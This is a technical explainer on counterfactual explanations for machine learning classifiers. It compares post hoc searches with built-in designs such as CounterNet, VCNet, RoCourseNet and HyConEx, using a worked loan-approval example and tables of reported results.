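# Counterfactual explanations built into learned models

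## What a built-in counterfactual explanation is and when to want one

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have had to differ for a machine learning model to give a different, chosen output. It takes the form of an altered input, close to the original, for which the same model gives that output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the best-known early version in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 but would have offered it if the income had been £45,000.

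Unlike a counterfactual, an attributive explanation scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the output, for example as a heatmap over the pixels of an image. A counterexample is a case that refutes a general claim about the model, and it need not be close to the input being explained. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes key factors, which answer "why?", from counterfactuals, which answer "why not?".

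Most counterfactual methods are post hoc. They start from a finished model and compute the altered input with a separate procedure that had no part in training. A built-in counterfactual comes from the model itself or depends on its training. Several quite different designs fit this description.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the score, income − 2 × debt − 1, is at least 0, with both amounts in units of 10,000. An applicant with income 4 and debt 2 has a score of 4 − 4 − 1 = −1, so the model rejects the application.

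The inputs that score exactly 0 form a straight line, the decision boundary, and the shortest route to a line is perpendicular to it. The model's coefficients, 1 and −2, give that direction. Adding a times these coefficients to the applicant's features moves the applicant to (4 + a, 2 − 2a) and raises the score by a + 4a = 5a. The applicant needs one more point, so a = 0.2, and the nearest counterfactual is income 4.2 with debt 1.6. Changing only one feature also works, either by lowering debt to 1.5 or by raising income to 5.

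| Counterfactual (income, debt) | Straight-line distance | Sum of the two changes | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.2, 1.6) | 0.45 | 0.6 | 2 |
| (4, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (5, 2) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

A neural network has no such formula, because its boundary can bend anywhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore set up a search. With x for the original input, x′ for the candidate counterfactual, f for the model, y′ for the desired output and d for a distance, the search looks for the x′ that minimises

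λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a prediction loss, which penalises candidates that miss the desired output, and the second penalises candidates far from the original. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. The search closely resembles ordinary training, except that it adjusts the input instead of the model's weights.

On the loan model, with a target score of 0 and squared straight-line distance for d, the best x′ for a given λ has a score of −1/(5λ + 1). At λ = 1 the search stops at about (4.17, 1.67), where the score is −0.17, still a refusal. At λ = 10 the score is −0.02. Any finite λ leaves x′ short of the boundary, so Wachter and colleagues raise λ and solve again until the score is close enough to the target. They also run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result, because a single run can get stuck in a local minimum.

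The choice of d can change which counterfactual is nearest. The mixed change is nearest by straight-line distance, but cutting debt alone is nearer by the sum of the changes. Wachter and colleagues recommend the sum, with each change divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely the feature varies across the data. If that deviation were 2 for income and 0.5 for debt, raising income to 5 would be a distance of 0.5 and cutting debt to 1.5 would be a distance of 1. The income change would then be the nearest counterfactual, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

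Their experiment on law school admissions data shows the same effect in a real network. For a student with a prior grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, they looked for changes that would lower the predicted first-year grade to the average. Plain squared distance, with race held at its original value, gave a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. The weighted sum left the grade average unchanged and lowered the exam score to 34.

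### What makes a counterfactual a good one

Validity is the share of counterfactuals that do change the model's decision when someone feeds them back in. All three in the table pass. An answer of income 4.1 and debt 1.8 would fail, with a score of −0.5. Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the original input, and sparsity is how few features it changes; the table shows that the two can disagree. (Some papers use "proximity" for closeness to the training data, which is a separate matter.)

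Plausibility is how much a counterfactual resembles real cases of the target class. For a loan, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, take this to mean that an applicant who follows the advice should end up with a credit profile like those of people who repaid. Checking this requires the records of past borrowers as well as the bank's formula. Some counterfactuals, though, are clearly implausible even without those records. Suppose a second applicant has income 0.5 and no debt, and so a score of −0.5. The nearest counterfactual is (0.6, −0.2), which means an income of 6,000 and a debt of minus 2,000. It is valid and very close, but impossible because debt can't be negative. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with race, which their data coded as 0 or 1. Their search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4, so they had to force the variable to be either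 0 or 1.

A counterfactual is actionable if the person could make the changes it describes. If the first applicant's salary is fixed for the year, only the debt reduction is actionable, and a model that used age would need a rule against counterfactuals that lower it. Not every explanation needs to be actionable. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for an explanation: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to get a better one next time. Once they had forced race to take a valid value, the counterfactuals for black students included a change of race to white. That change is useless as advice, but it is probably the most valuable result the search could have found for someone contesting the prediction.

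Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation represents what the model does, whether or not the explanation looks sensible. The debt of minus 2,000 is faithful because the bank's rule would approve it. Changing the example to an income of 6,000 and no debt makes it look more reasonable, but it is no longer faithful because it scores −0.4 and the rule would not approve it. An income of 10,000 and no debt is possible and would be approved, so a counterfactual can be both plausible and faithful. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) reports that the two can also go together in neural networks. A search designed for plausibility produced more faithful counterfactuals when the model had learned a more plausible picture of the data.

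Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating faithfulness from other criteria and treating it as a matter of degree. The loan example supports treating it as a matter of degree, because "Debt 15,000 would have been enough" is true, yet an applicant who hears only that may conclude that income made no difference. Altmeyer and colleagues require more than truth about a single point. They define a counterfactual as faithful if it very probably belongs to the inputs that the model has learned to associate with the target class.

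Amgoud and Cooper prove that several sets of desirable properties are incompatible, which is part of the reason no method can maximise everything at once. For instance, no method can always return an answer, mention only values that differ from the original, and guarantee that those values change the decision whatever the other features are. A debt of 1.5 is enough to change the decision for the applicant with income 4, but an applicant with income 3 and the same debt still scores −1. Nearly all existing methods give up the guarantee, so their answers hold only if the other features stay the same.

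These measures also may not track what people care about. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), 167 participants rated 85 counterfactuals for qualities such as plausibility and satisfaction. Their ratings generally correlated weakly with seven automatic measures, including sparsity and proximity, and the correlations varied by dataset. Combining the measures did not reliably improve the match. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could detect only large effects, so it may have missed modest correlations. Still, a good score on these measures is poor evidence that a person will find the explanation good.

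### The case against searching afterwards, and the case for it

The most common complaint is about computing time, because a search solves a new optimisation problem for every input, often from several starting points. Guo, Nguyen and Yadav (2023), in *CounterNet*, consider this unworkable where time is short, for example on a smartphone. The time depends heavily on the method. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compared 14 post hoc methods on 18 datasets and measured computing times from under one second, for the search of Wachter and colleagues, to over 470 seconds. A developer can also avoid the search without a built-in design, by training a generator for a model that is already finished. A generator is a network that outputs a counterfactual in one forward pass.

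A deeper objection is that a post hoc search cannot influence training. Guo and colleagues argue that this leaves explanations badly aligned with the model, so they either fail to change the decision or require larger changes than necessary. The newer benchmark by Furman and colleagues weakens the claim that they fail to change the decision, since most of the methods it tested on individual inputs reached perfect validity. Some also scored well on plausibility, though no method was best on every measure. The search method of Wachter and colleagues found counterfactuals close to the original input, but these could fall where real data are scarce.

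A search cannot change the model. It can hold the applicant's income fixed and return a debt of 1.5, but it cannot reduce the necessary repayment, because that depends on the coefficient of debt, which is set in training. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore want to hold models, rather than explanation methods, accountable for whether explanations are plausible and actionable.

*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) gives evidence that the fault can lie in the model. A flexible classifier can contain small pockets where it predicts a class without any training case of that class nearby, and a search for the nearest counterfactual may land in one. Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. To look for unjustified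 ones, they sampled many points around each input, up to the distance of the nearest correctly classified training case of the other class. They linked nearby points that the model assigned to that class into groups, then widened the region until each group either connected to a training case or stopped growing.

Depending on the dataset and classifier, between 29% and 81% of inputs had at least one unjustified counterfactual in their neighbourhood, with the highest figure coming from data on criminal reoffending. These percentages overstate the danger somewhat, since an input counts even if only a tiny region of its neighbourhood is unjustified. The average share of unjustified points among the possible counterfactuals ranged from 0.05% to about 27%. Laugel and colleagues then tested three existing methods on only the risky inputs, where that share exceeded a quarter. Between 63% and 100%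 of the counterfactuals the methods produced were justified.

The bank's rule has no such pockets. Its approved region is everything on one side of a straight line, so a straight path within the region connects any two approved points. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression, which also draws a straight boundary, is safe by design. But justification only rules out isolated pockets and does not make a counterfactual plausible, so even the debt of minus 2,000 passes their test.

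It is also debatable how far this counts against post hoc search in particular. A search that lands in a pocket has described the model correctly, because the pocket is a defect of the classifier. Someone with access to the training data could run the test of Laugel and colleagues afterwards and discard the unjustified answers, but the developer has to change the model to remove the pockets.

The great advantage of post hoc methods is that they work on models that are already trained. Those that need only inputs and outputs also work on models owned by someone else. A regulator examining a lender's proprietary model, or a bank that bought its scoring system from a supplier, usually cannot retrain the model. Researchers who propose built-in explanations tend to concede this advantage. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*,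 accept that post hoc explanations may be the only option for trained models, and Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues (2022), in *VCNet*, say the same of counterfactuals.

### Three questions to ask of a built-in design

Authors use "self-explaining", "end-to-end" and similar labels for designs with little in common. It is more informative to ask three things about the predictor, the part of the model that makes the decision, and about the counterfactual that goes with it:

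- Does the model output the counterfactual without a search?
- Did the explanation objective shape the predictor's weights?
- Does the model compute its decision from the same quantities that appear in the explanation?

CounterNet and VCNet train a predictor together with a generator, which produces counterfactuals quickly because it doesn't need a search. The generator is a learned approximation, so its output can be wrong. For example, a generator attached to the bank's model might output income 4.1 and debt 1.7, which scores −0.3, and an applicant who acted on it would be refused again. Running the output back through the predictor catches this error and takes very little computation.

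Shaping the predictor's weights changes which counterfactuals exist. Counterfactual training, the method of Altmeyer and colleagues, only shapes the weights. It generates counterfactuals during training and penalises the model when they look unlike real cases of the target class, but the finished model still needs a search to explain a decision. Training a predictor and a counterfactual generator side by side does not guarantee that the explanation objective affects the predictor, because a developer can block the generator's loss from altering the predictor's weights. A reviewer therefore has to check which loss updates which part.

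The requirement that a model use the same quantities to decide and to explain goes back to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining neural networks. Such a network turns the input x into a small set of interpretable concepts h₁(x), …, hₖ(x), computes their relevance scores θ₁(x), …, θₖ(x), and combines the products θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) into its output, in the simplest case by adding them. The explanation is the list of concepts and scores that the network used to decide. The bank's rule is the simplest example, with income and debt as the concepts and fixed relevance scores. In a deep network the scores vary with the input, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a training penalty that makes them behave like the coefficients of a linear model near any given input.

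Self-explaining networks give attributive explanations, not counterfactuals, but they still set a standard for counterfactual designs, which is that the explanation should play a part in producing the output. Guyomard and colleagues acknowledge that VCNet does not meet this standard. They call it self-explainable because the generator constrains the predictor during training, although the explanation plays no part in producing the output. The bank's rule meets the standard with no special training, because the score and coefficients that produced the refusal also give the counterfactual (4.2, 1.6) in one line of arithmetic.

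### When building it in is worth the trouble

The need for counterfactuals is clearest where someone has to justify a decision to the person it affects. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises a ruling about a customer in Austria. A mobile operator had refused the customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by a specialist firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that handing over the algorithm would not be a sufficient explanation, but that it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

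That ruling does not require a built-in design, and a post hoc search on Dun & Bradstreet's model could supply the information. The argument for building explanations in is that a company can plan for them. As Guo and colleagues point out, a company that knows it will owe explanations controls its own model and doesn't need a method that works on every company's. The effort makes most sense when the company will train the model anyway and must explain a large number of decisions quickly, or when it wants something that only the weights can provide, such as less dependence on features people cannot change. It is hardly ever worthwhile for a simple linear model, since the formula is already there.

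Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin (2026) observe in *AVCG* that counterfactuals from both searches and single-pass generators often become invalid when the underlying model changes, as it can after retraining. Suppose the applicant pays the debt down to 1.5, but the bank meanwhile updates its rule to require income − 2 × debt − 1.2 to be at least 0. The new score is −0.2, so the bank refuses the applicant again. An applicant who aims for the exact boundary has no margin for even a small update.

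### Encoders, latent spaces and variational autoencoders

Many counterfactual generators, built-in or not, use a type of network called a variational autoencoder to keep their outputs plausible. An autoencoder combines an encoder and a decoder, and developers train it to reproduce its input. The encoder turns an input into a shorter list of numbers. For example, a loan application may have dozens of fields, many of them related, and an encoder might compress them to ten numbers that capture most of what distinguishes one applicant from another. The decoder rebuilds an application from those ten numbers.

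The latent space is the space of all such short lists, and each applicant is one point in it. Moving that point and decoding the result changes many fields at once, ideally in ways that fit together, so that a higher income comes with a matching tax bill. This makes latent space attractive for counterfactuals, but an ordinary autoencoder doesn't guarantee that the changes will fit together. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that its codes can gather in isolated clusters with large empty regions between them, and a point from an empty region may decode to nonsense.

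A variational autoencoder addresses this by encoding each input as a probability distribution over latent points, usually a bell-shaped one with its own centre and spread. Training minimises

−E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where z is a latent point, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for input x, and p(x | z) is the decoder's distribution over inputs given z. The first term is small when the decoder can rebuild x from points that the encoder's distribution supplies. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It pulls every encoding towards the same standard bell curve p(z), called the prior, so that the encodings overlap and leave fewer gaps. Points drawn from that region should then decode to something resembling the training data.

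A variational autoencoder uses a single encoder for all inputs. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) contrasts this with older methods that ran a separate optimisation for each data point. A generator that replaces a counterfactual search likewise avoids a separate optimisation for each input.

In the conditional version, the encoder and decoder also receive a label, such as "refused" or "approved". Because the label gives the class, the latent point only needs to represent everything else about the applicant. To produce a counterfactual, Guyomard and colleagues encode a refused applicant, keep the latent point, switch the label to "approved" and decode. The output should be a similar applicant from the approved group, but only running the predictor can confirm that it would approve the loan.

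## Training a predictor and a counterfactual generator together

One way to get a counterfactual from a single forward pass is to switch the label in a conditional autoencoder. A more direct way is to train a network to generate counterfactuals, penalising it whenever its output fails to change the decision. CounterNet (Guo et al., 2023) does this while training the predictor. An earlier version of CounterNet inspired VCNet, which keeps the joint training but replaces the penalty with the label switch.

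### CounterNet step by step

CounterNet consists of three small networks. An encoder compresses the input x into a latent vector z. The predictor turns z into a second vector, p, then turns p into a probability for each class. The generator takes z and p, joined end to end, and outputs the counterfactual x′. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the encoder compresses 29 numbers to 10, the predictor computes another 10, and the generator expands the combined 20 back into 29.

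The predictor computes p just before the probabilities, so p carries information about where the applicant stands relative to the decision boundary. The generator receives p so that it doesn't have to infer this from z alone.

During training, x′ then goes back through the encoder and the predictor to get the model's decision on the counterfactual, so that training can penalise failures. Guo and colleagues remove this second pass once training ends. A bank would do better to keep it, because no one can tell a failed counterfactual from a successful one without running it through the predictor.

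Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses, each averaged over the training data. Here y is the true label, 0 or 1, and ŷ(x) is the predicted probability of class 1:

- Prediction loss: L₁ = (y − ŷ(x))²
- Validity loss: L₂ = (ŷ(x) − (1 − ŷ(x′)))²
- Proximity loss: L₃ = (x − x′)²

The weights are 1, 0.2 and 0.1. The validity loss is smallest when the counterfactual's predicted probability equals one minus the original prediction. Suppose the predictor gives the applicant with income 4 and debt 2 a 0.3 probability of approval, so the target is 0.7. The loss is zero if the counterfactual gets 0.7, and (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it gets only 0.4. For a borderline applicant at 0.48, the target is 0.52, which leaves hardly any margin above 0.5.

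### Why the losses need separate updates

Updating all three networks at once on the weighted sum is the simplest procedure, but it works badly. Guo and colleagues explain why by proving two lemmas.

The first says that the prediction loss and the validity loss have opposed gradients. It assumes that the prediction is on the correct side of 0.5 and that the counterfactual almost coincides with the original. Putting x′ = x in the validity loss turns it into (1 − 2ŷ)², and the two gradients become

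∇L₁ = 2(ŷ − y)∇ŷ  and  ∇L₂ = 4(2ŷ − 1)∇ŷ

The dot product of the two gradients is 8(ŷ − y)(2ŷ − 1) times the squared length of ∇ŷ, which is negative for every correct prediction. Suppose the refused applicant is in the training data as someone who defaulted, so y = 0, and ŷ = 0.3. The product is 8 × 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.96 times that squared length. The prediction loss pushes ŷ down towards 0, while the validity loss pushes it up towards 0.5, the only value where ŷ = 1 − ŷ.

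The lemma covers only the limiting case where the two points nearly coincide, but the conflict also appears in practice. When Guo and colleagues trained the predictor and generator with one combined update, validity on the Adult dataset was 0.64, compared with 1.00 for the finished method.

The second lemma concerns robustness. A predictor's Lipschitz constant is the steepest rate at which its output changes as its input changes. If the counterfactual stays close to the original and the prediction on the original is already about right, the validity loss can fall only when the two predictions move further apart. Because the two points are close, a large difference between their predictions means that the predictor has a large Lipschitz constant.

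In the loan example, suppose the generator proposes cutting debt from 2 to 1.9, which the bank would still refuse. The validity loss can fall because the generator learns to propose 1.5 instead, or because the predictor starts to approve a debt of 1.9 while still refusing 2. The second change gives a valid and very close counterfactual, but only by making the predictor erratic. It also makes the predictor more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with slight and usually meaningless changes that cause an error.

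CounterNet makes two updates for each batch of training data. The first reduces the prediction loss. The second freezes the encoder and predictor and changes only the generator's weights to reduce the validity and proximity losses. With this freeze, the predictor was about as stable under adversarial attacks as an ordinary classifier, but it was clearly less stable without it. In the paper's appendix on problems with more than two classes, the second update still covers all the weights, so a reimplementation should use the update rule from the main text.

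### Results on four datasets

Guo and colleagues tested CounterNet on Adult and three similar datasets: Credit, on missed payments; HELOC, on homeowners applying for a line of credit; and OULAD, on students dropping out of online courses. For comparison, they trained the encoder and predictor alone as an ordinary classifier and ran eight other methods on it, including the search of Wachter and colleagues. Distance in the table is the average change per feature, with continuous features scaled to run from 0 to 1.

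| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary classifier | Accuracy: CounterNet | Validity: search | Distance: search | Distance: CounterNet | Distance: CounterNet trained post hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.831 | 0.828 | 0.76 | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.276 |
| Credit | 0.813 | 0.819 | 0.92 | 0.123 | 0.132 | 0.247 |
| HELOC | 0.717 | 0.716 | 1.00 | 0.154 | 0.125 | 0.153 |
| OULAD | 0.934 | 0.929 | 1.00 | 0.101 | 0.075 | 0.099 |

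CounterNet's validity was 1.00 on all four. It produced a counterfactual in 0.39 to 0.79 milliseconds, while the search took 1,340 to 1,706 milliseconds. In training, each pass through the data took about three times as long as it did for the classifier alone.

A counterfactual can be a small total distance from the input and still change many features. CounterNet altered 64% of the features on Adult and 91% on Credit, and none of its losses rewards leaving a feature unchanged. Guo and colleagues note that people will ignore tiny changes, such as half a gram of sugar a day, so they also tested the counterfactuals after reversing every change of less than 2 units. Across six datasets, at least 93.7% of CounterNet's counterfactuals still changed the decision. For three search methods on breast cancer data, the share of counterfactuals that changed the decision fell from at least 99% to between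 20% and 70%. With the small changes removed, CounterNet's counterfactuals on HELOC still changed 17 of 23 features on average.

One of their examples also shows that a valid counterfactual can be far from good advice. In it, a person with a high-school education reaches a predicted income above $50,000 by getting a doctorate and cutting their working week from 48 hours to 33.5.

CounterNet performs less consistently outside tabular data with two classes. On forest data with seven classes, all of its counterfactuals still changed the decision, but accuracy fell from 0.911 to 0.887 and the counterfactuals were about twice as far from the originals as those found by the search. On images of handwritten ones and sevens, only 52.4% of its counterfactuals changed the decision.

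### What joint training buys if the predictor stays the same

The prediction loss does not depend on the generator, and the other two losses never update the encoder or the predictor. Apart from random variation, the predictor therefore ends up the same as if it had been trained without a generator. This explains why accuracy barely changes, but it also means that CounterNet's training can't move the decision boundary to make counterfactuals more plausible or easier to act on. CounterNet is no more built-in than a generator added afterwards, if "built-in" means that the explanation objective shaped the predictor's weights.

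Guo and colleagues argue that joint training still aligns the generator better with the predictor. As evidence, they report a post hoc variant (last column of the table), in which they trained the predictor fully and then trained the generator against it. This generator was nearly as good as CounterNet at changing the decision, with a validity of 1.00 on three datasets and 0.99 on OULAD, but its changes were 22% to 87% larger.

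The post hoc variant has the same architecture, so the difference must come from how the training ran, but the paper does not establish what caused it. The generator may benefit from training against a decision boundary that starts simple and becomes more complicated, rather than against the finished one from the start. Or the joint version may simply have had a more suitable learning rate or more training, since Guo and colleagues report that CounterNet is sensitive to the learning rate. Their ablation gives one figure per dataset with no spread across runs, so it is hard to know how much of the gap would remain after careful tuning.

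Another CounterNet experiment suggests that the benefit does not require control of the deployed model. The researchers trained CounterNet's predictor to imitate a finished black-box model and trained the generator alongside it. Validity was 0.98 or 0.99. The average distance was 0.217 on Adult and 0.138 on Credit, much closer to full CounterNet than to the post hoc variant, but on HELOC it was slightly worse than both. A bank that bought its scoring system from a supplier could therefore get much of CounterNet's benefit. Joint training probably produces a better generator without making the decisions easier to explain.

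Access to the predictor's internal vectors also helps the generator. When the generator didn't receive p, the distance on Adult rose to 0.256. When the generator and predictor shared no layers, the distance rose to 0.257 and validity fell to 0.96.

### VCNet and the switched class

Guyomard and colleagues avoid the conflict between losses by not training on counterfactuals. In VCNet, shared layers turn the applicant into a vector, and the predictor turns that vector into class probabilities. A conditional autoencoder encodes the vector and the probabilities as a latent point, and is trained to reconstruct the applicant from that point and the probabilities. The total loss adds a standard classification loss to the autoencoder's loss. Since no term pushes the model toward a different decision, one ordinary update per batch is enough.

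VCNet generates counterfactuals only at inference time. Suppose a bank has three outcomes, "refuse", "offer a smaller loan" and "approve in full", and the predictor gives an applicant the probabilities [0.6, 0.3, 0.1]. VCNet encodes the applicant with these probabilities, swaps the two largest to get [0.3, 0.6, 0.1], and decodes the same latent point with the swapped vector. The output should be a similar applicant whose most likely outcome is a smaller loan. The user could also choose the target class. With only two classes, VCNet sets the target class to 1 and the other to 0 instead of swapping the probabilities. In both cases, the predictor may give the decoded applicant probabilities that differ from the new vector, because that vector is only an input to the decoder.

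Keeping the latent point unchanged is supposed to keep the counterfactual close to the original. Guyomard and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three classes by randomly nudging the latent point before decoding. The nudged counterfactuals were further from the original for two pairs of classes, as expected, but closer for the third pair, so the unchanged latent point had not given the nearest counterfactual there. Guyomard and colleagues suggest this happened because the two classes in that pair lie close together.

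They compared VCNet with CounterNet on six datasets. They measured plausibility as the distance from each counterfactual to the nearest real case with the same predicted class, divided by the average distance between such cases. Lower numbers are better in both pairs of distance columns.

| Dataset | Distance from original: VCNet | Distance from original: CounterNet | Distance from real cases: VCNet | Distance from real cases: CounterNet | Validity: VCNet | Validity: VCNet trained post hoc |
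|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.71 | 7.16 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| HELOC | 5.60 | 4.41 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| OULAD | 11.66 | 11.96 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Breast cancer | 5.27 | 1.51 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Student | 19.90 | 19.86 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Titanic | 15.43 | 15.15 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.38 |

VCNet's counterfactuals were more plausible on all six datasets but required larger changes on five. On the breast cancer data, they were more than three times as far from the originals. Guo and colleagues found much the same trade-off in their own comparison. VCNet's changes were about 34% larger, but its counterfactuals were closer to the training data on three of four datasets. The agreement is fairly convincing because each team had a reason to favour its own design.

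VCNet's counterfactuals also changed the predicted probability more. On Adult, the probability of the target class rose by 0.76 on average, compared with 0.61 for CounterNet. This fits the two designs, since VCNet sets its decoder to generate an example that certainly belongs to the target class, while CounterNet is trained to generate one whose prediction mirrors the original. VCNet also worked on images, with a validity of 0.99 on handwritten digits, although the task was not the same as the one CounterNet failed.

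Joint training matters much more for VCNet than for CounterNet. In VCNet's post hoc version, Guyomard and colleagues trained the predictor first and then an autoencoder with separate layers, and validity fell to between 0.38 and 0.84. CounterNet's post hoc generator still had a validity loss that tied it to the predictor, whereas VCNet's autoencoder had only the predictor's probabilities. The comparison isn't entirely fair for Adult, where the post hoc autoencoder trained for 10 passes through the data and the joint model for 250. But both models trained for the same number of passes on Student and OULAD, and validity still fell to 0.46 and 0.74.

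Joint training affects VCNet's predictor, unlike CounterNet's frozen one, because the autoencoder's loss also updates the layers it shares with the predictor. This effect is the VCNet paper's only reason for calling the model "self-explainable", since the explanation plays no part in the output. The effect is also indirect, because the loss trains the shared layers to keep enough detail to reconstruct an applicant but does not measure the quality of the resulting counterfactuals.

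### How much faster a generator is than a search

The gap between less than 1 millisecond and more than 1,000 was a large part of the original case for CounterNet, but some of that gap came from slow software. *ReLax* (Guo, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents a library that runs the search for a whole dataset at once instead of one person at a time. For the roughly 32,000 people in Adult, the search of Wachter and colleagues took 1,890 seconds with an older library and 3.85 seconds with the new one. The new time is about 0.12 milliseconds per person, less than CounterNet needed in the 2023 tests, although the hardware and measurement method were different.

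The generator is still faster when both methods run in the new library. On a census dataset of 10 million people, the generator, CounterNet, took 1.71 seconds and the search took 252.53 seconds, or 69.03 seconds when the work was spread over several devices. A lender that sends out refusal letters overnight would hardly notice the difference. There is more reason to use a generator when one customer is waiting for an answer on a phone, because running many searches at once doesn't remove the successive steps within each search.

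The same benchmark weakens the earlier claim that CounterNet balances validity and proximity better than other methods. Across 14 datasets, CounterNet was among the best for validity, but another generator was better for proximity. Guo, Xiong and colleagues found no clear winner on the balance between the two.

### Fixed features and shifting models

Some features have to stay fixed. A crude way to ensure this is to let the generator change any feature and then reset the fixed ones to their original values. In the loan example, suppose the generator proposes income 4.2 and debt 1.6, but the applicant's salary can't change this year. Resetting the income gives (4, 1.6), which scores −0.2, so the bank would refuse the loan.

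Guo and colleagues instead restore the fixed features during training, before calculating the losses. A proposal of (4.2, 1.6) then counts as a failure, and the generator learns to cut the debt further. They apply the same restriction when generating counterfactuals after training. On Adult, Credit and OULAD, this left validity unchanged and changed the average distance by less than 0.01. The method handles features that must not change at all, but it does not capture more complicated limits, such as the fact that a doctorate takes years to earn, so the person's age must also increase.

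The model itself can also change, as in the earlier example where the bank's new rule refused an applicant who had paid the debt down to 1.5. A debt of 1.4 would have scored 0.2 under the old rule and exactly 0 under the new one, so another 1,000 of repayment would have protected the applicant. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *RoCourseNet*, train CounterNet's generator to leave this kind of margin. For each batch of training data, the method works as follows:

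1. Copy the predictor and shift every training input slightly at random.
2. Train the copy for two steps on the shifted inputs, much as a bank would retrain on new data.
3. Adjust the shifts, within a fixed limit, so that the copy rejects more of the current counterfactuals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 seven times in all, and then use the final copy in the validity loss when updating the generator.

The generator therefore learns to produce counterfactuals that remain valid when the model has shifted in nearly the worst way the limit allows. Shifting the data instead of the copy's weights keeps the change realistic, because a slightly different dataset could have produced the new model.

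Guo, Jia and colleagues tested this on about 450,000 American business loans from 1994 to 2009. They trained on one year at a time and checked the counterfactuals against models from the other years. On average, 96.9% of RoCourseNet's counterfactuals remained valid on those models, compared with 88.5% for the ordinary search and 63.9% for CounterNet. CounterNet's thin margins are a plausible reason for its low figure. Joint training can thus make counterfactuals more likely to fail when the model changes, even if they are all valid for the original model.

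The extra protection had little downside on this dataset. Training took 32 minutes instead of 22, accuracy was almost the same as an ordinary classifier's, and the changes were no larger than CounterNet's. On a dataset of German credit records with only 1,000 cases in each version, robust validity rose from 70.6% to 96.4%, but the average change was about a fifth larger. Guo, Jia and colleagues attribute the larger changes to the lack of data, and their loan results improved as they added data.

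This kind of training also works without a built-in design. Applying it to a simple post hoc generator on the loan data raised robust validity from 60.7% to 90.6%. It requires the training data and the predictor's weights, so it can't be used on a model whose owner keeps them secret. Because the training limits shifts to 0.1 on features that range from 0 to 1, it prepares the generator for gradual change in the applicants but not for a bank rewriting its lending policy.

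### Newer designs, and one that updates the classifier

*HyConEx* (Marszałek, Książek and colleagues, 2025) lets the counterfactual loss change the predictor, which CounterNet prevents by freezing the predictor's weights. HyConEx is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another model. For each applicant, it produces a small linear classifier with one row of weights per class. The row for a target class also serves as the explanation, because subtracting it from the applicant's features gives the counterfactual.

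HyConEx uses the same hypernetwork to make predictions and generate counterfactuals. Each counterfactual goes back through the hypernetwork during training, and the losses for validity, distance and plausibility update the same weights that make the prediction. The plausibility loss uses a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how common an input is within each class, to penalise counterfactuals that are too rare.

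On ten datasets, at least 97.5% of HyConEx's counterfactuals changed the decision, but they were often further from the original than those of competing methods. The classifier also seems to lose some accuracy. Marszałek and colleagues compared HyConEx with the same type of hypernetwork without counterfactuals on 18 datasets, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. HyConEx scored lower on 13 and higher on 4. On the Adult dataset, the score fell from 0.915 to 0.872. Marszałek and colleagues call the overall difference slight, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but a builder should still expect some loss of accuracy. The second CounterNet lemma is a reason to also test such a model against adversarial attacks.

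Marszałek and colleagues describe HyConEx as the first deep learning model in which the classifier itself returns counterfactuals. CounterNet and VCNet had already produced both a prediction and a counterfactual from one network, so the claim holds only in the narrower sense that HyConEx uses the same weights to classify an input and to generate its counterfactual.

*An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (2025) describes an earlier design that shares even more than VCNet, with the encoder acting as the classifier and the decoder as the generator. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) replaces the autoencoder with a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise in small steps. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) trains its generator for an existing classifier, so researchers are still developing post hoc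 generators as an alternative.

### Choosing a design and spotting its failures

A builder who is satisfied with the classifier and only wants quick explanations should train it without the explanation losses, as CounterNet does. Training a post hoc generator as well, and tuning it just as carefully, is worthwhile because it may be good enough and it leaves the existing model unchanged. A builder who wants a classifier with better counterfactuals has to let the explanation losses affect its weights. HyConEx does this with counterfactuals from the classifier's own weights, and Altmeyer and colleagues do it without any generator.

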